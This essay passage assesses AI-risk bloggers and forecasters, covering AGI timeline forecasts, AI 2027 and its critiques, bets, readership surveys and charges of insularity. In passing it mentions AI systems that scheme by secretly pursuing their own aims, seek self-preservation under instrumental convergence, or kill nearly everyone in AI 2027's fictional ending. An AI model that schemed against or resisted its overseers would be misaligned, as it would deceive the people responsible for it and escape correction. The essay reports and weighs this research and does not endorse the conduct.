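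In a reply on LessWrong, one writer rejects most of this. The writer argues that multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel, but fails when the forecaster doesn't understand one of the quantities at all. Averaging several anchors can hide that failure. The evolutionary anchor consisted mostly of computation by nematode worms, which the writer took as a sign that the numbers were no longer relevant to the question. The writer also argues that Yudkowsky, who had dismissed the whole approach and expected new techniques to overtake it, was closer to the truth. Alexander had written that no such shift had happened, but the writer cites test-time compute, which lets a model do more calculation while it answers, as the kind of technique Yudkowsky meant.

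The reply is right that a lucky average doesn't validate its inputs. Its verdict for Yudkowsky is a bit generous, because "sooner than 2050" is much easier to get right than a specific date. Alexander's corrected forecast of 2030 is also less of a success than it looks, because AGI has not arrived and the date matches only what forecasters now believe.

Cotra has kept making testable forecasts. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called her software forecasts much too conservative. That retraction now looks premature, because METR's figure in November was 27 hours, which makes her January guess look quite good. The comparison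 is rough, since METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

AI 2027, written by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Alexander and two others and published in April 2025, tells one detailed story instead of giving a wide range of dates. A fictional American company automates coding in early 2027, then AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The story has two endings, one in which the AI kills nearly everyone and one in which the company slows down in time. The scenario reached politicians as well as bloggers.

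*AI 2027* describes faster progress than some of its writers expected. Alexander wrote at the time that there was "only like 20% chance" of events moving that fast, though the overall pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. Lifland explained on the podcast AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that every added detail makes a story less likely, but a detailed story gives people something specific to examine. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, many readers will remember only the title, but the outcome will be consistent with Alexander's stated odds.

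In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the model behind the dates. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 5.4, then 4.9, and infinitely many doublings take 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after five years, whether it starts at an hour or a second. Titotal objected that this assumption largely determined the results, had little theoretical support and fitted the historical data badly.

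Lifland, replying for the authors, accepted some of the corrections but defended faster-than-exponential growth, arguing that an AI able to do everything people can do would have no limit on task length. He also said that the authors' dates were based on judgment as well as the model. His argument is a reason to expect the curve to bend upward eventually, but it doesn't show that this will happen before 2028, and titotal's criticism was mainly about that timing.

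The authors have since revised their dates several times. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, had slipped to late 2029 by the start of 2026. In April he brought it forward to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The result depends on how they average. Their main methods gave 58% to 66%, but averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They also judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

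In November 2026 a single report changed their minds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7 times, a level reached five months earlier than in AI 2027. All of them now think that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Their estimates of the chance that an AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

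In June Alexander mostly deferred to the group's forecasts, and preferred Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones. Lifland has since changed his forecast, and even the lowest of the group's new estimates is above Alexander's 25%, although the group is forecasting a more demanding kind of AI.

Others drew similar conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that simple extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that "we are running out of time", but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. The RSI in his title stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

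There are good reasons not to rely so heavily on this report. It covers one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model, the chance of so large an acceleration by November was less than 4%. A surprise of that size could mean that the model was wrong, as the project concluded, or that the measurement was wrong.

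Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. The measure was the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolations from METR's results predicted tasks 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and the AI 2027 scenario predicted tasks more than 110 times longer than either. Some gap is unsurprising because real office work is messier than a test, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, it will seriously weaken the case for expecting AI to replace researchers next year.

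### Two wagers

Alexander's best-known bet on AI was for much lower stakes. In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a fox and an astronaut but often put the lipstick on the wrong one. Alexander expected bigger models to fix this. A commenter called Vitor disagreed, and in June they bet $100 on five prompts, including a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if an AI could get at least three of the five right by June 2025, with ten attempts at each.

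Alexander claimed victory in the bet after three months. A reader had run the prompts through Google's Imagen, with robots in place of people because Imagen could not be used to generate people. Alexander judged that three of the pictures passed, but Vitor and many readers disagreed, and Alexander withdrew the claim. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o produced pictures that met the conditions before the deadline, and Alexander won.

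He was right about the date, and he made the bet early enough that he ran a real risk of losing. His reason is harder to confirm, because GPT-4o differed from DALL-E 2 in more than size. It drew pictures with the same model that handled language, and that change of design may have mattered as much as size. The false start also shows how much the result of a bet can depend on the judge. The two men had agreed on the prompts, the number of tries and the deadline, but they still disagreed about whether a picture was good enough.

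Freddie deBoer tried to avoid that problem by using official statistics. In February 2026 he offered Alexander a $5,000 bet that the American economy would still look broadly normal three years later. Under his terms, unemployment could rise as high as 18%, and he set similarly wide limits for growth, inflation, share prices, white-collar employment and inequality. He would win only if every condition held.

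A bet that depends on many easy conditions is riskier than it looks. If there were fifteen independent conditions, each 98% likely to hold, the chance that all of them held would be about 74%. Economic statistics aren't independent, since a depression would break several limits at once, so the risk of losing is below 26%. But it is at least as high as the risk that the most fragile condition fails. DeBoer would also lose if something other than AI wrecked the economy. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, pushed American unemployment to almost 15% in April 2020.

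The bet is narrower than the two writers' disagreement. Alexander's June figures imply only a small chance that AI will do half of knowledge work by early 2029, so he could expect deBoer to win and still think AGI is likely in the 2030s. A win for deBoer would count against the AI 2027 timetable much more than against Alexander's median.

### Dynomight's chess games, and what a short record can show

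In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight had a range of language models play the chess program Stockfish on its lowest setting. Nearly all lost badly, including newer and larger ones. The exception, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played very well. It is an older OpenAI model that completes text instead of chatting.

Readers proposed many explanations, including that OpenAI had secretly connected the model to a chess program. Dynomight ran more experiments and posted a partial answer a week later. GPT-4o played much better when the prompt included a few worked examples, or when it had to write out the game so far before choosing a move. Dynomight's best guess was that OpenAI's models were trained on more good chess games than the open models were, and that training them to chat made their chess skill harder to bring out.

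Dynomight's first result was an accurate record of those games but would have been a poor guide to what the models could do, because a bad score can come from the way the tester words the prompt. This matters for larger tests too, since a sceptic who tries one prompt and an enthusiast who tries fifty may report very different abilities for the same model. Other people could cheaply repeat and vary Dynomight's experiment, which is how the explanation improved so quickly.

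None of these results is enough to rank the writers as forecasters. Alexander gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a sceptic might have given it 5%. If AGI did not arrive by then, the result would favour the sceptic by only about 1.3 to 1 (95% against 75%), which is hardly any evidence. If it did arrive, the result would favour Alexander by 5 to 1, but it would still be a single event, and people tend to remember the striking forecasts.

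For several years on Slate Star Codex, Alexander published dozens of predictions each January and graded them all a year later, checking whether the things he called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. He generally did well. But most of the predictions covered a single year of politics or his own life, where he had plenty of past experience to draw on, so his success is weak evidence that his AGI forecasts are accurate.

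## Who reads the blogs, what influence can be shown, and whether they are insular

Alexander regularly surveys the readers of Astral Codex Ten, and 5,975 people took part in 2025. They are the best sample of his audience but not a random one, since people who fill in a blogger's questionnaire are probably keener than his average reader. They are also few compared with the number who read his protest in 2020. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) highlights answers on politics, Long COVID, architecture, cryptocurrency and much else. Only 7.4% had a favourable view of Donald Trump, up from 4.3% a year earlier. None of the highlighted answers is about AI, so they don't show whether readers share his 20% risk estimate or his dates.

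The answers do show that the comment section is a poor guide to the readership. Alexander says that whenever he writes about crime, nearly all the commenters seem to demand tougher punishments. But 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first shoplifting offence, and 66% wanted a month or less for a tenth. Respondents were also more lenient than commenters about homeless encampments. Most would leave them alone, apart from arresting people who harass others and perhaps committing those who seem mentally ill. Alexander suggests that commenters may be arguing about a second-best policy, because courts can't reliably tell who is dangerous. That might explain the difference over encampments, but not over shoplifting. A simpler explanation is that people with strong views write more comments, which probably happens under his posts on AI too.

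### From readers to influence

Calling the blogs influential can mean that important people read them, that important people cite them, or that anyone acts differently because of them. Prominent readers are easy to find. Buterin is one, and the forecaster Nate Silver interviewed Mowshowitz for his book *On the Edge*. In *Substack and Other Blog Recommendations*, Mowshowitz recalls years when everyone he knew stopped what they were doing to read a new Slate Star Codex post.

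The most powerful reader on record is JD Vance, the American vice president, though he read AI 2027, a scenario Alexander helped to write, rather than a blog. Axios' *First look* (2026) states as fact that he read it, while Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says only that he appeared to refer to it. Vance's own words favour the Axios account. He told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, that he was worried about AI and had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". The guest was almost certainly Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had interviewed about superintelligence that May in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). This is the best example of a senior official citing the network's work, but it doesn't show that anyone in the White House reads Alexander's or Mowshowitz's blog.

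Staff at AI companies read the scenario too. In *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, urges policymakers and the public to absorb the scenario. It says about a dozen people at leading companies gave feedback before publication, in which case company staff influenced the scenario rather than the reverse. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind tell him the story seems less wild to them than to the public, because many of them expect something like it. If so, the scenario didn't need to persuade them. She also puts its readership at over a million in the first few weeks.

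It is much harder to show that any of this reading changed a decision. In February 2025 Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A few months later, after Vance had read AI 2027, Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critique on LessWrong, treats this answer as proof that the scenario failed completely with the official it most needed to reach. It argues that only people already deeply invested in AI safety would finish the story believing that safety was its point.

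A reader replied that this was uncharitable. American policymakers have spent a decade treating every new technology as a contest with China, the reader argued, so a vice president who doesn't dismiss a pause outright is a very good result for one piece of writing. The reader has a point, but Douthat raised the subject, and there is no earlier answer from Vance to compare with this one. Officials started to reconsider AI safety about a year after the Paris speech, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to a new frontier model. That seems a likelier cause than an essay from the previous year, although the essay may have shaped how some officials understood what the model could do.

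The evidence about people's careers is better. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, funds much of AI safety research. In a 2024 survey of people involved in the movement, 8.4% had first heard of it through ACX, up from 4.4% in 2022. 25.4% said the blog was important in getting them involved, and 59.2% said the same of 80,000 Hours.

These figures for ACX are probably too high, because 14.6% of respondents reached the survey through the blog itself. Excluding those respondents lowers the shares to 4.6% and 16.8%, which are probably too low because some of the people excluded were recruited by the blog. Less committed members credited ACX more often than highly engaged ones (31% against 20.6%), so it may be better at interesting people in the movement than at getting them deeply involved. Effective altruists also work on global poverty and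 animal welfare, so an unknown number of the blog's recruits have nothing to do with AI.

An older survey, run in 2020 by the funder Open Philanthropy, covered a group closer to AI safety. Most of its roughly 200 respondents were involved or interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to protect the far future and includes much of the work on AI risk. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose lists the influences that ranked highest on every measure, among them 80,000 Hours, university groups and the writings of Yudkowsky, Peter Singer and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. LessWrong was in a second tier. Slate Star Codex is in neither list, but Rose published only part of the ranking, so it may have narrowly missed inclusion. Respondents also reported negative effects from rationalist organisations and writing more often than from others. This probably understates how many people they put off, because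 anyone they had driven away completely would not have been in the sample.

Both surveys rely on people's memory of what influenced them, and someone who arrived through a blog might have arrived anyway through a friend. The clearest case of ACX changing what readers do is its voting guides for some American cities, which are unrelated to AI. Among readers who had a guide for their city and voted, about half said it changed their vote. Alexander estimates the total at about 500 votes. Voters often know little about the minor offices on a ballot, so a guide they trust can change their votes for those offices more easily than an essay can change a law.

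Mowshowitz may have more direct influence. In his Thanksgiving post of 26 November 2026, he gave thanks that many people listen to his advice "in both public and private", and that he is now trusted to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in. Two weeks earlier he was on his way to The Takeoff, a conference in Washington, to give a talk on keeping up with AI when time is short. The claims about advice and money are his own. He names no fund, sum or recipient, and nobody he has advised confirms that the advice made a difference. If the sums are as large as he suggests, his grants may have done more than his posts, since a grant pays for work that might not otherwise happen.

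### The case against the network

The fullest account of insularity is Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which covers AI safety researchers and LessWrong but does not name these blogs. The researchers left academia partly because it was slow and poorly funded, and built their own system of training, grants and publication. Funders and researchers now live and work in a few buildings in a few cities, and many are friends, partners or former colleagues. One funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses.

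The blogs get much of their evidence from their own circle. Alexander, Cotra, Mowshowitz and AI 2027 all rely on METR's measurements. METR began inside another AI safety organisation, whose founder is married to a senior AI adviser at the funder Coefficient Giving. Several METR researchers came from AI companies, and others from groups linked to effective altruism. Cotra worked for Coefficient Giving before she joined METR. These ties don't make METR's numbers wrong, but when four bloggers agree because they have all read the same METR report, their agreement is only one piece of evidence.

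The complaint about peer review is also about research. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, defends publishing without it, arguing that the field moves too quickly to wait the three months or so that even the fastest conferences take. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. One answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Some academics complain that newcomers who never read the older literature keep reinventing its methods.

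Blog posts aren't expected to go through peer review, so this objection applies to the bloggers only indirectly, through the research they cite. A group of academics quoted in Transformer has compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with research from 50 years ago that reported finding language in apes. They write that most of the scheming papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected superintelligence soon and may read too much into what a model does. The academics take the danger seriously and want stricter experiments. A blogger who shares the expectations behind such a paper and reports it quickly is unlikely to catch such an error.

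The network's private vocabulary makes it harder for outsiders to join in. In one survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such terms. The survey doesn't show whether this is because sceptics haven't done the reading, as people in the network can conclude, or because only people who already find the subject convincing bother to learn its terms. Mowshowitz admits that the AI Futures Project's blog is much easier for a newcomer than his own. He also says the whole point of his AI coverage is to save people from having to read other AI blogs, so readers who use it that way will see the field mainly through his choices.

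He can also be quick to dismiss outsiders. In *AI #194*, from November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) predicted that if nothing dramatic happens in 2027, some people will say that everyone who thought it possible has been discredited. He considers this bad logic and "usually in deeply bad faith". He is right about the logic, since half of all events should come later than a well-calibrated forecaster's median. He also accepts that the forecasters should lose some credibility. But he has called most of these critics dishonest before they have made the argument, which gives his readers a reason to ignore them if the forecasts fail.

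Some insiders complain of similar treatment. A co-founder of Mechanize, the company that sponsored Decker's post, had worked at the research group Epoch AI and still considers himself an effective altruist. After he helped start the company, a well-known activist called him a "sellout and traitor". The co-founder wrote that slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value in the movement. Several members called the activist's attack unreasonable, and one who disagreed with the co-founder asked others not to vote his comment down. Others thought he had damaged trust by moving from a group with AI safety funding to a company meant to speed AI up. People could object to that conduct without thinking his views on AI were forbidden.

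The Scholar's Stage made the harshest charge in 2021. In a footnote to its essay on the New York Times dispute, it described rationalists continually urging people to give part of their income to stop "Skynet", the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, and asked, "If this is not a grift, what is?" Demaree was disappointed that the author made no specific objection to the idea of AI risk. A commenter offered a kinder reading, that it is sensible to distrust anyone who wants your money, however elaborate their reasons. The charge of insincerity is weak, because some of the people issuing these warnings have given up fortunes to do so. The concern about incentives is stronger than it was in 2021, because far more money and many more jobs now depend on the belief that AI is dangerous.

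Matthew Yglesias, a political blogger whom Mowshowitz recommends, had a more practical complaint. He said he didn't write about AI getting out of control because the smart people he knew who did had few "smart, tractable policy ideas" for dealing with it. Demaree's answer in 2022 was to put some AI research under American arms-export rules, which are so burdensome that they would work like a tax. The network now has more policy ideas, though they may not be tractable. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Alexander thinks talks with China would probably fail to produce a good pause if they began today.

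### How far the charge holds

If the network is insular, its members' estimates should be closer to one another than to outsiders'. In February 2026 the organisers of a private summit on existential risk surveyed their invitees and published answers from 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety.

| | Alexander, June 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of AGI | by 2027 | by 2030 |
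| 50% chance of AGI | by 2034 | by 2033 |
| Risk estimate | 20% | 25% |

The leaders' definition of AGI requires it to do more than 90% of all jobs, including physical ones, while Alexander's requires only 90% of knowledge work. One leader would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had been about computer jobs alone. If that is typical, the group's median on Alexander's definition would be between 2030 and 2032, which would make him a little more conservative than they are. Their risk figure covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so it should be compared with a number somewhere between his 20% and his 44%. The leaders also disagreed widely about the risk, with individual answers from 5% to 95%.

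They agree much more about timing. The middle half of the leaders put the 50% date between 2031 and 2036. When 2,778 published AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, the middle half of their dates ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Part of the difference arises because the researchers were asked about automating every task, not 90% of jobs, and part comes from progress since then. But much of it probably comes from who was asked. The blogger titotal, who had criticised the AI 2027 model, pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have little reason to become AI safety leaders.

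One member of the community thought the summit made this worse. He wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by central figures to read, polled them, and then announced that the leaders agreed. His example was the danger of people using AI to seize power. Several of the memos had promoted this concern, and 43 of the 59 wanted to give it more resources. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading any. The objection about the invitations is harder to answer, and the organiser mostly accepted it.

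Alexander's closeness to this group's forecasts therefore adds little support to either side's numbers. He defers to the AI Futures Project on dates and reads the same research, so his forecasts would probably be close to the leaders' whether they were right or wrong. His views on risk aren't confined to the network. In the 2023 survey of researchers, which Grace also led, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In another survey, AI researchers named the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3% gave priority to existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a person can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about something nearer. The bloggers differ from most researchers more in putting the danger first than in believing it is real.

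The best evidence against insularity is how often these writers argue in public. Alexander challenged Pinker, who rejects nearly all his premises, and answered him at length. Alexander also gives a 25% chance that AGI will arrive after 2045, which is later than the median forecast of any of the 59 leaders. Mowshowitz says he disagrees profoundly with most of the writers he recommends, and he counts Marginal Revolution among his two most valuable blogs even though its position on AI exasperates him. When many of his peers moved their forecasts earlier after METR's November report on Anthropic, he told readers that there had been "too much updating" and that they should also be ready for the world to look mostly normal in 2029.

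Blogs that argue openly can still be insular in some ways. In the dispute over whether careful companies should stop building AI, Alexander, Mowshowitz and Buterin all assumed that superintelligence might come soon and might kill everyone. They disagreed about what to do next, and a reader who doubted either assumption would have found little in the exchange to test it. Such a reader can comment, but the shoplifting answers show how easily a few loud commenters can drown out a large majority.
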